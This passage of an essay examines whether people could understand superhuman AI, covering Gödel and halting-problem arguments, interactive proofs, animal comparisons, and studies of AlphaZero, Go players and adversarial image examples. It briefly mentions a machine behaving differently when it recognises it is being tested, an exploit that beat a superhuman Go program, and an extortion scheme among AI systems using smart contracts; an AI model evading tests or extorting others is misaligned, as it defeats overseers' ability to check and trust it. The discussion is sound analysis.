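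But someone who cannot prove a statement may still be able to understand its proof. A proof in T′ is a series of small steps, and someone who has only ever used T can check each one. The only new thing is the axiom, which may take up a single line. They may doubt the axiom, but they will know exactly what it claims. Set theorists often work out in detail what follows from axioms about enormous infinite sets while disagreeing about whether those axioms are true.

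It is also doubtful that the theorem applies to human minds. The computer scientist Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, points out that it would apply only if people never made mistakes in reasoning and reasoned entirely by formal rules. Psychologists have plenty of evidence against both assumptions, and even Gödel, Turing and Einstein made mathematical errors in their research. In an ordinary formal system, a single contradiction makes every statement provable, including 0 = 1, but people regularly contradict themselves and can still do simple arithmetic correctly.

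Gödel's theorem would apply much more clearly to a superhuman machine that reasoned by fixed formal rules than it does to us. The theorem is therefore a poor way to show that we could not understand such a machine.

Yampolskiy uses the theorem differently. He pairs each of a machine's decisions with a mathematical conjecture and each explanation with a proof. He concludes that some decisions have no explanation, because some true conjectures have no proof. But he grants that the pairing need not preserve what a decision means. If it doesn't, the lack of a proof for some statement about whole numbers has no bearing on why a bank's computer refused a loan. He also says in the same paper that every decision comes entirely from the machine's program and its data. A complete account of each decision therefore exists, though it may be long and unhelpful.

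### Machines with oracles

Wolpert's second hierarchy begins with Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. This is the halting problem, and a good deal of mathematics can be put in its terms. In *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, Charlesworth (2014) describes a program of fewer than two dozen lines that looks for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. Knowing whether this program stops is the same as knowing whether the theorem is true.

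If a computer had an "oracle", a device that instantly answered every halting question about ordinary programs, it still could not answer all such questions about programs that use the oracle. It would need a more powerful oracle to answer those, which would have the same limit, and so on without end. Computers at each level can answer questions that computers at lower levels could not, however long they ran. Wolpert concludes that wherever our own minds are in this hierarchy, there are possible minds above them.

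But nobody has built an oracle, or knows of a physical process that could serve as one. Every real computer is at the bottom of the hierarchy, including those that run the most powerful AI systems. A person with unlimited paper and time could compute anything these machines can. Yampolskiy concedes that people and superintelligent machines would belong to the same class "theoretically, given infinite time", but he thinks that in practice they would differ as simple automata differ from more powerful ones. For example, a machine whose memory can grow can check whether the brackets match in a formula of any length, but a machine with a fixed memory cannot. If it can keep track of only five open brackets, it will fail on a formula that has six open at once.

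People with pencils don't have a fixed memory, though, because they can keep track of as many brackets as they have paper for. In practice, a superhuman machine would differ from them in speed and memory, which are both soft limits.

Wolpert also describes hierarchies in which the higher computers can solve more problems within the same time limits. These hierarchies are closer to the real difference between people and machines. But in the best-known case, the polynomial hierarchy, nobody has proved that the levels differ.

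Wolpert does not think these results address his deepest worry, which is about ideas that nobody could conceive of, just as a single-celled organism cannot conceive of a question. People can describe oracles and prove theorems about them, so they can at least conceive of the abilities they lack. None of the theorems bears on whether there are ideas people cannot conceive of.

### Charlesworth's comprehensibility theorem

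The closest result to a proof of step 3 is a theorem that Charlesworth first published in 2006 and that Yampolskiy cites in support of incomprehensibility. It concerns an agent A, which may be a person, a group or a machine, and a program S that tries to answer halting questions. Suppose A can correctly deduce certain facts about S's answers, including whether S gives a wrong answer, for every program S could be asked about. Then, according to the theorem, A can also correctly deduce that S lacks A's own ability to answer halting questions.

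Charlesworth explains the idea behind the proof with a program he calls CheckMate. CheckMate runs S on the question "Does CheckMate stop?" It then runs forever if S outputs "yes" and stops if S outputs "no". If S never outputs an answer, CheckMate never gets past running S, so it also runs forever. S therefore gives either a wrong answer or none.

Suppose A can deduce which of these happens. If S gives a wrong answer, A knows the other answer is right. Otherwise, S must give no answer, so A knows CheckMate runs forever. Either way, A can correctly answer a question that S cannot. Charlesworth warns that this informal version is not a proof, because it relies on vague notions such as a human's "correct proof". The theorem replaces these notions with exact definitions in a formal system.

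It follows that A cannot deduce all those facts about S if S can answer every halting question that A can. This holds whether S is A's equal or its superior. Unlike the argument from Gödel's theorem, this argument doesn't require A to be infallible. So there is a proof that a weaker reasoner cannot deduce everything about a stronger one.

However, Charlesworth's theorem rules out very little. A falls short if there is even one program for which it cannot deduce whether S answers wrongly. Consider a program that answers a halting question by going through all possible proofs from the standard axioms of mathematics, shortest first, until it finds one that settles the question. With unlimited time, it would answer every halting question that mathematicians could settle from those axioms. Assuming that the axioms never lead to false answers, the theorem implies that mathematicians who rely on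 them alone cannot always deduce whether this program answers wrongly. Yet a student could write the program, and how it works is easy to understand. The mathematicians' failure is, roughly, that they cannot deduce that their own axioms are reliable.

The theorem is about deduction, which Charlesworth distinguishes from understanding. His 2006 statement of it used the word "understand", but he removed the word in 2014 to make the statement clearer. To connect deduction with understanding, he adds an assumption he calls Knuth's Thesis, after the computer scientist Donald Knuth. The assumption is that fully understanding a phenomenon requires, among other things, being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. That may be reasonable for full understanding, but doctors understood a great deal about how the heart pumps blood long before anybody could simulate a heart.

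Yampolskiy also concludes that a system which does not comprehend itself could not explain itself. Even if that is right, someone else might be able to explain the system.

Panigrahy and Sharan reach a related result about AI systems in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. If S is accurate, it cannot answer whether CheckMate ever stops, so CheckMate runs for ever. People who trust S can therefore work out something that S cannot tell them. So no system can be accurate, trusted and at least as good as people at every question. The theorem leaves open whether an accurate, trusted system could beat people at every question they care about, since CheckMate exists only to defeat S.

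### Proofs too long to read

When time is limited, the length of an explanation becomes a serious obstacle. Yampolskiy includes length among his reasons for incomprehensibility, and mathematics supports him on this point, because some short statements have only enormously long proofs.

No formula that a computer can calculate gives a maximum length for the shortest proofs of all provable statements of a given length. If one did, a computer could use it to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. If a program stops, a record of its run proves that it does, so the computer could search all the proofs up to the maximum length for one showing that the program stops. If it found none, the program would run for ever. Turing proved that no computer can solve the halting problem, so there can be no such formula.

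Gödel announced a related result in 1936, now known as the speed-up theorem. Moving from a formal system to a stronger one can shorten some proofs by more than any factor fixed in advance. For a formal system T, take the statement "This statement has no proof in T with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". A proof that short would make the statement false, so if T proves only truths, no such proof exists and the statement is true. T can also prove the statement, by checking that no shorter string of symbols is a proof of it. But since the statement is true, any proof of it in T must have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. Astronomers estimate that the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could write that proof down.

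The same example shows that the length of a proof depends on what one assumes. Anyone who accepts that T proves only truths can show in two sentences that the statement is true. If a machine's proofs were too long for people to read, teaching people a single new axiom or definition might make those proofs short. This isn't guaranteed to work, but a long proof in one system is not evidence that every proof of the same statement is long.

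People reach their limit well before 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 8 hours a day, 250 days a year, for 50 years would read 250 × 60 × 8 × 250 × 50 = 1.5 billion words. Reading the weights of a language model with 100 billion parameters, at one number per word, would take about 67 such lifetimes. Following a proof is much slower. At a page an hour on the same schedule, a person could follow 100,000 pages in 50 years, and the original classification of the finite simple groups would take at least five of those years.

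A thousand people could divide 1.5 trillion words among themselves, but someone would still have to understand how the parts fit together. This problem is real, since computers have already produced proofs that nobody could read through. But the theorems about length show only that some statements have no short proof. Logicians constructed many of the known examples specifically to have this property, and nobody knows how common such statements are among the results people most want to understand. The theorems are therefore not enough to establish step 3, which is a claim about stronger minds in general.

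### Predicting a better player

A weaker mind cannot predict everything a stronger one will do. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made this point about superhuman intelligence, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains it with chess. If you play worse than a champion, you cannot predict every move the champion would make, because otherwise you could make those moves yourself and play just as well.

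This argument is close to a proof, but it applies only to predicting *every* move. A club player can guess many of a champion's moves, especially when there is only one sensible way to recapture a piece. If the player has a 90% chance of guessing each move correctly, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 40 moves of a game right is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. The few moves the player misses may well decide the game.

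The result is much easier to predict. Chess organisations rate players on the Elo scale, which turns a difference in rating, *d*, into the stronger player's expected score:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a gap of 800 rating points, the stronger player's expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10⁻²), or about 0.99 per game. The weaker player can expect about one point from 100 games, and anybody who knows the two ratings can predict this without knowing how to play chess. Hayek thought people could make this kind of prediction about complex phenomena, foreseeing the pattern but not the particular events.

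People can understand chess moves that they failed to predict. Commentators regularly explain moves they did not see coming, because following a line of play takes less skill than finding it. A move can also be unpredictable without being brilliant. A grandmaster can't predict every blunder a beginner will make, but can still understand how beginners play.

But an Elo forecast relies on a long record of games, and a new machine acting in the wider world would have no such record.

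### Checking what one could not have found

Following a line of play is easier than finding it, and many other problems also have solutions that are easier to check than to find. In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons wrote that probably nobody but himself would ever know which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799. Finding them by dividing by each prime number in turn takes more than 8,000 divisions, but anyone told that they are 89,681 and 96,079 can confirm it with one multiplication.

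According to the P ≠ NP conjecture in computer science, as Charlesworth paraphrases it, there are problems for which an algorithm can quickly check a proposed solution but no algorithm can quickly find one. Decades of failure to find quick methods count in its favour, but nobody has proved it. If it is true, a weaker mind can sometimes check answers that it could not have found in the time available.

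In other cases there is no short answer to look over, but a checker can still test a claim by asking questions. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. In a standard example, a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and his friend says that one is red and the other green. He shows her one ball in each hand, then puts his hands behind his back and chooses at random whether to swap them. He shows her the balls again, and she has to say whether he swapped them.

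If the balls are different colours, she will be right every time. If they are identical, she can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right each time. Her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is (½)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. After 20 right answers, the man can be almost certain that she was telling the truth, but he still has no idea which ball is red, what the difference looks like or why her claim is true.

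The test shows only that his friend can tell the balls apart, and she might have used a scratch that he overlooked. His choices must be random and hidden from her, or she could pass the test with identical balls.

Interactive proofs can go much further than this. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that a checker with modest computing power and a source of random numbers can test a far more powerful machine's claims by questioning it. This works for any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the solution took. One such problem is working out which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. The checker doesn't need to trust the machine or understand how it plays, because a false claim will almost certainly fail the questioning.

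Shamir's theorem also concerns a weaker reasoner and a stronger one, and it suggests that the weaker need not always take the stronger at its word. But it applies only to claims that can be stated exactly in mathematical terms. "Red can force a win from this position" can be stated that way, but nobody knows how to do the same for "this machine will never deceive its owners".

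## Does the comparison between animals and people hold between people and machines?

Step 3 has no general proof, so it rests mainly on a comparison with animals. A chimpanzee cannot understand a mortgage, no matter how well someone explains it. If a machine's intelligence exceeded ours by as much as ours exceeds a chimpanzee's, we might likewise fail to understand it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison well known in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls a system a quality superintelligence if it can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, rather than just doing human tasks faster. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the book, he explains the idea by comparing people with other animals. Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein near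 the left-hand end of a scale of intelligence that extends far to the right.

Both men were writing about what a machine might be able to do. Yampolskiy adds that people could not understand such a machine, because the gap between them would be too wide for communication. He thinks a superintelligence would have more trouble explaining some of its decisions to the smartest person alive than a scientist would have explaining quantum physics to a disabled four-year-old raised by wolves.

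The comparison holds only if whatever stops chimpanzees from understanding us would also stop us from understanding a superhuman machine. The size of the gap in intelligence isn't enough to show that. If chimpanzees fail because they lack something that people have, their failure is little evidence that we would fail too.

Bostrom also compares quality superintelligence with the advantage that most people have over those who lack a particular mental ability. This comparison is much more hopeful than the one with animals. Someone with face blindness may not recognise her own children by sight, but she knows what recognising a face is, can test whether other people do it, and can read a scientific account of how they do it. A machine might likewise have abilities that no person has and still be intelligible to people.

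### Asking and being taught

People who don't understand something can say where they got lost and return with a better question. Chimpanzees can learn a lot from people, but they need much more help than people do. At Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, a chimpanzee called Ai learned to label small quantities with numerals. Each new numeral took her about as long as the ones before, whereas children eventually grasp how counting works and continue on their own.

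A defender of the comparison can reply that teaching has limits too. Many people never understand quantum mechanics, even after years of trying. Yampolskiy proposes measuring an algorithm's difficulty by the minimum intelligence needed to understand or develop it. He accepts that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than developing it, but thinks both could require more than any person has.

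But that minimum isn't fixed. In the 1680s only a handful of people in Europe could follow calculus, and now hundreds of thousands of teenagers pass exams in it every year. Their brains are no better than their ancestors', but mathematicians found clearer definitions and teachers found easier ways to explain the subject. A concept that nobody can follow today may therefore become understandable with a better explanation, though some concepts may have no explanation simple enough for people.

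### Human makers and human writing

Unlike chimpanzees, who did not design the more intelligent species, people design the machines. Yampolskiy points out that this used to make AI easy to understand, because engineers wrote down the rules that human experts used and the program followed them. With a neural network, engineers choose the design and the training method, and training sets the weights. Engineers don't know what each weight does, much as a dog breeder knows which dogs mated but not what each gene does.

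People might not design the later machines. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book, describes a "seed AI", built by people, that makes a smarter version of itself, which then makes a smarter one still. But step 3 would also be a problem for these machines. If a weaker mind cannot understand a stronger one, each machine could not understand its successor and would have to improve it partly by trial and error, as engineers do now.

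Current language models also learn largely from human writing. They start by learning to predict the next piece of text, and a model can better predict how a cake recipe or an account of a murder trial continues if it picks up the distinctions that human writers make. This is some reason to expect that people and language models share many concepts, though a model could also rely on patterns in the text that no reader has noticed.

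Machines that learn by trial and error can go beyond human concepts. Yampolskiy stresses that machines can reach superhuman performance with "zero human knowledge", and cites a 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against an earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. During training it rediscovered standard sequences of moves that human players had worked out over centuries, and it later came to prefer some sequences that nobody had known.

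AlphaGo Zero and human players arrived at some of the same ideas because they were playing the same game. The same may happen outside games, because any system that has to predict how stones fall will need something like the concept of gravity. But the program also went beyond what people knew, and nothing in its training limited it to human ideas. Developers now use trial and error on language models too, rewarding them for correct answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one model trained this way often mixed languages in its written reasoning, which made it hard to read. A bilingual reader could still follow much of it. But the more a machine learns from results instead of human examples, the less reason its training gives us to expect that it will share our concepts.

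### Inspection and explanation

Engineers can save every number in an AI system, run it again on exactly the same input, and change a single number to see what happens. By contrast, neither chimpanzees nor people can record every nerve cell in a working human brain.

Yampolskiy replies that people may be able to read something without understanding it. He says anyone could, in principle, convert an AI system into a large tree of "if" statements. Each statement would be clear, but there could be far too many for a person to follow. If his imagined mortgage program used 100 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, a complete tree could have 2¹⁰⁰ branches, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

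An investigator doesn't have to read the whole tree, though. To find out why the program refused one applicant, she can change each of the 100 facts in turn and see whether the decision changes, which takes 100 runs. Changing every pair of facts takes 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 more. She might miss an effect that depends on many facts at once, so her explanation could be incomplete. But she would have evidence about the program's behaviour that didn't depend on trusting the program.

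People can also ask a machine that uses language to explain itself, and then question its answer. Yampolskiy objects to relying on this because a system may not understand how it reached a decision, in which case even an honest explanation would be a guess. He also thinks an explanation becomes less accurate as it becomes easier to understand, so a machine could simplify an explanation until it was false.

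A new concept can make an explanation both simpler and more accurate. Astronomers once explained the motion of Mars with combinations of circles, and made their models more complicated to fit what they saw. In 1609 Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with a single ellipse, which was simpler and fit the observations better. Yampolskiy's trade-off between accuracy and simplicity is therefore most plausible when people are limited to the concepts they already have. However, a new concept that improves both may not exist for every decision a machine makes.

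A chimpanzee can't ask a banker for his reasons or have him decide the same case again with different facts. Investigators can do both with a mortgage program, which lets them test its explanations. Suppose the program reports that it refused an applicant because her income was too low. Investigators can raise the income, leave everything else unchanged and run the program again. If it still refuses her, the explanation was at best incomplete.

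This kind of test is harder to run on a machine that acts in the wider world, because investigators cannot repeat events there under the same conditions. A machine could also behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested. People would still have much better means of studying the machine than chimpanzees have of studying us, but they might still fail.

### Is intelligence a single scale?

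Yudkowsky's line treats intelligence as something a mind can have more or less of. The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, arguing that intelligence consists of many different abilities. He doubts that anyone could rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do. Kelly concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

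Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They agree in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* that intelligence is not a single quantity, but see no reason for progress in AI to stop close to human ability. They write in *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?* that two people are hard to compare if one composes better music and the other writes better novels, but that it is silly to insist they are equal if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand.

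Suppose someone scores two minds on 2,000 skills, weights each skill by importance, and adds up the results. A mind that is better at every skill gets the higher total whatever the weights, so people can call it more intelligent without agreeing on a single scale. If it is better at only 1,999 skills, the other mind can get the higher total only if its weighted advantage in the remaining skill exceeds its weighted shortfalls in all the others combined. Kelly's objection that intelligence has no single scale is therefore strong when people are compared with squirrels or narrow AI systems, but weak when they are compared with a system that beats them at nearly everything.

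Kelly doubts that anyone could build such a system. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind cannot outperform specialised ones at their own jobs. This has proved only partly true. General language models have overtaken many programs built for a single language task, though they still lose to dedicated chess programs. A general system can also use a chess program as a tool, just as a person can.

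Even if Kelly is right about scales, his view doesn't make machines easier to understand. He expects AI to be a kind of alien intelligence, as different from human thought as a propeller plane is from a bird, and his list of possible minds includes one whose logic people could not understand. A machine that differs in kind from people could be unintelligible to them without being superior. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, which also criticises linear models, notes that people rank narrow AI below themselves even though it does some tasks better. A system ranked near the bottom could still be harder to understand than a clever colleague.

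### How much room is there above us?

Kelly also asks why people assume the limit of intelligence is far above us, when we might already be at it. James Miles argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024) that natural intelligence has reached its ceiling. Once human brains could share complex ideas, he says, culture rather than genes held large groups together, and natural selection could no longer make people smarter. He thinks the same would happen on other planets, so intelligent aliens would have an average IQ of about 100.

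But natural selection did not stop when culture began. The ability to digest milk in adulthood, for example, has spread over the past 10,000 years among peoples who kept herds. Even if Miles is right, he has explained only why evolution would stop making minds more intelligent. More intelligent minds may still be possible, and engineers don't have to wait for natural selection to produce them.

Bostrom takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we fill that role because we got there first, rather than because we are ideally suited to it. This is plausible, but people may not have started a civilisation as soon as they were clever enough. People with brains about as large as ours lived for more than 200,000 years before anybody farmed or wrote. Climate and accumulated culture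 probably mattered too, so we may learn little from the first civilisations about the minimum intelligence required.

People who think there is little room for intelligence above ours often argue, like Deutsch, that humans have crossed a threshold and can now understand anything, given time and paper. Deutsch and Bostrom could both be right. Someone who has just learned to read is barely past the threshold of literacy, yet can in principle read any book in the language. A professor reads much faster and takes in far more, but there is no further threshold past which more books become readable.

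Critics object that nobody can say what IQ score would mark the threshold above which a person can understand everything, although some people should fall just below it. If the ability to understand instead rises gradually from one person to the next, it might continue to rise beyond the cleverest person. Reading weakens this objection a little, because children become literate gradually and there is still nothing beyond being able to read. But the comparison is limited because nobody has a list of everything there is to understand, while the goal of learning to read is known.

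Speed alone could also open a wide gap. Bostrom says in his 2009 essay that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. If a whole machine thought a million times faster than a person, it would do about 2,700 years' worth of thinking in a day, which is roughly the time since Homer. Students today learn the main results of that period in about two decades of education, so a lead of that size need not make anything permanently unintelligible. But in the two decades they took to catch up with the machine's first day, it would do another 20 million years' worth of thinking. Bostrom suspects that better designs and learning methods could matter even more than speed, but admits that their effects are harder to predict.

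### Limits of machine minds

Most of the limits philosophers claim for human minds would also apply to machines. Fodor's argument applies to any mind with a fixed set of basic concepts, and the version based on Cantor's proof applies to every system that thinks in finite strings of symbols. A superhuman machine would therefore be unable to grasp some truths, although these might not be the same ones that people are unable to grasp.

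Superhuman machines have had weaknesses that people could understand. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a program that normally beats the best professionals. He slowly surrounded a large ring of its stones, and the program failed to detect the danger, which human players can spot easily. People needed another computer program to find this weakness, but they had no trouble understanding it. More training can reduce such weaknesses, so they are poor examples of permanent closure, but they do show that a machine can be much better than people overall without being better in every respect.

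Yampolskiy's counting argument would also limit how well some machines could understand people. He thinks a human mind can never fully understand a mind with many more possible states. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its nerve cells, while many language models have fewer than a trillion weights. Connections and weights are not strictly comparable, but by this kind of counting such a model could never fully understand a person, even though it can predict quite well how a person will finish a sentence.

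Wolpert hopes that our successors will escape some of our limits. Chance events in a species' distant past, which he calls "frozen accidents", still restrict what it can become. He thinks that a species designed by people, or an AI, might escape these restrictions. He expects successors with abilities far beyond ours within 50 to 100 years.

However, a machine that learned from human writing might inherit some of those accidents, including our reliance on strings of symbols. Trial and error might teach it concepts that people never had, but would also make it less like us. The training most likely to free a machine from human limits is therefore also the most likely to make it hard for people to understand.

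Wolpert expects the biggest change to come from many AI systems interacting, rather than from one very powerful system. He considers smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Suppose systems A and B make such a contract, and a third system, C, can read it before it takes effect. C demands money from A. If A refuses, C will promise to pay A a bonus that depends on what A does under the contract. The bonus could leave A worse off than paying C would, because once B knows about it, B will expect A to act differently and will change its own plans.

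Because smart contracts can contain almost any program, no general method can predict what they will do. Wolpert concludes that networks of AIs will soon pose problems that people cannot solve even in theory. But no ordinary computer can solve the halting problem, so the AIs could not solve all of these problems either. And the extortion scheme, though strange, is comprehensible, since it can be explained in a few sentences.

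His other example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when simple trading programs helped push the Dow Jones share index down about 1,000 points within minutes. Wolpert says that nobody has a formal understanding of what happened. That autumn, American regulators published an explanation in which the crash began with one very large automated sale, but economists have disputed it. None of the programs was nearly as intelligent as a person. The crash was hard to understand because so many things affected one another so quickly, which can happen in a market without superhuman intelligence.

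Wolpert's essay ends by suggesting a way to find out whether there are things people cannot even conceive of. When our more intelligent successors arrive, he writes, "We can simply ask our question of them". This assumes that we could communicate with them at least well enough to understand "yes". Believing the answer would be harder, since we could not examine an idea we were unable to form. But the colour-blind man who tested his friend with two balls had a similar problem, and he became almost certain there was a difference he could not see. If a machine kept passing tests that nobody could pass with human concepts, people would have some evidence that it had concepts they lacked, even if they never learned what those concepts were.

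## Can people learn what superhuman machines know and see how they reason?

Chess and Go programs have played better than the best people for years, so researchers can look for concepts that the programs use and people lack, and then try to teach those concepts to people. If people learn a concept, it is within human ability. If they don't, that is much weaker evidence that the concept is beyond human minds, because the examples may have been badly chosen or the pupils may have needed more time.

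### Teaching a chess program's ideas to world champions

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted chess concepts from the program and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They counted something as a concept only if a pupil could learn it and use it on new problems.

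AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network, which judges positions, with a search through possible continuations. For each position, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the activations along the line of play that AlphaZero chose with those along lines it had searched and rejected. They looked for a list of weights *v*, one for each activation, that gave the chosen line the higher total at every step:

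*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

Here *z*⁺ stands for the activations in the chosen line and *z*⁻ for those in a rejected one. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of 6, 2 and 4 in the chosen line and 1, 2 and 5 in the rejected one. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 would give totals of 6 and 1, telling the lines apart with a single activation. The layer that supplied many of the concepts has 16,384 activations, and the method favours weights that are mostly zero to keep each concept as simple as possible. The researchers reversed the inequality to find plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

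To find advanced concepts, researchers used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it would be expected to score about 61% of the points against the other.

The researchers first tried teaching each concept to a program. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. It improved much more than it did when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples could teach it what would otherwise have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

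The researchers also wanted concepts that people did not already have. They fed grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and counted the independent patterns in the activations. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 patterns and the human games 7,857, although the positions were no more varied. A concept counted as novel if patterns from AlphaZero's games always reproduced its weights more accurately than the same number of patterns from human games. This test eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 survived the teaching stage and 17 or 18 survived both. But the novelty test only compares games, and a grandmaster may know an idea without ever having risked it in a game.

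In one puzzle that illustrates these concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king. White can then give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose the game.

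Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
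| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The results suggest that the lessons helped, but the evidence isn't overwhelming. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If the lessons had no effect, and each of the ten scores that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of at least eight rises would be 56 ÷ 1,024, or about 5.5%.

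The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves than usual. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who search for unobvious moves for a living. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

It is also unclear what the players learned. Even the researchers find it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for a given concept have in common. If the lessons worked, the grandmasters gained a feel for an idea that nobody could put into words. This is the reverse of a tesseract, which people can do calculations about but can't picture.

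### What Go players learned

Professional Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other superhuman programs had followed by the end of 2017. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, looking only at the first 60 moves of each game.

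They scored every move with KataGo, a superhuman program that estimates each side's chance of winning. A move's score is 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it loses compared with KataGo's choice. If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player's move scores 97.

The quality of Go play changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory and then rose sharply. The comparison allowed for differences between players, so the rise doesn't just reflect stronger players replacing weaker ones. After the programs appeared, the average score for most moves rose by about 0.6 percentage points. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so these small gains could add up to something like 18 percentage points.

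Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues found the point in each game where the sequence of moves first departed from every earlier game in their records. This point tends to come later as the records grow, because there are more games to match, but after 2016–17 it suddenly came earlier. The new moves also improved, from about 0.61 points worse than other moves on average to about 0.09 points worse.

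Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the programs' moves, so the researchers looked for improvement where memory would not help. About 40% of the players' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved as well. Moves late in the opening also improved, including those after move 21, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also responded better immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred moves. The rise in originality hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 computer moves to the historical records, as though players had already seen them.

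The study infers the machines' influence from timing, and other things may have changed in professional Go around the same time. It also used KataGo to rate play, so a player who picked up KataGo's habits would score well even where those habits made little difference. But scores stayed flat for 66 years and then rose sharply, which is hard to explain without the machines, and the memory tests suggest that players learned something general enough to use in positions no program had shown them.

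For example, Go teachers used to tell students not to invade a corner of the board early, because the opponent gets a strong wall of stones in exchange. Programs routinely invaded early. Professionals began to copy them and can now explain that the wall is often worth less than players had assumed.

People have learned superhuman programs' weaknesses too. The amateur who beat one by surrounding its stones did not need to understand its best ideas. When researchers later trained programs to resist that trick, new attacks still beat them.

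### Alien concepts

These players learned some of what the machines knew, but some researchers expect advanced machines to use concepts that people could not grasp at all. Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on the inner workings of neural networks, has suggested that networks might become easier to understand as they approach human ability, because their concepts become clearer, and then harder again as they surpass it.

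Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the opposite view as a conjecture they call the principle of explanatory optimism. According to this principle, people can understand the algorithms that neural networks learn, at least when those algorithms also work on cases outside the training data. They argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does by finding the causes inside it, cannot succeed unless the principle is true. That gives researchers in the field a reason to hope the principle is true, but it isn't evidence for it.

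Some evidence comes from chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts correspond closely to patterns in AlphaZero's activations. Like AlphaGo Zero, the program had arrived at human ideas by playing the same game as people.

The best evidence for alien concepts comes from image recognition. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT altered photographs so slightly that people saw no difference, but a network that had correctly recognised a dog, for example, now classified it as a cat. They labelled each altered photograph with the network's new answer and trained a second network on the results. Almost every label looked wrong to a person, yet the second network did far better than chance at recognising cats and other things in ordinary photographs. The invisible changes must therefore have carried real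 information about what those things look like.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this work among examples of networks using concepts that are not obvious to people. People can't see anything catlike in these patterns, but they discovered them, can produce them at will and understand in general why a network uses them. Much the same is true of ultraviolet light, which people can't see but know through detectors. The example shows that a network can use a pattern that looks meaningless to people, but it falls far short of showing that people could never understand the pattern.

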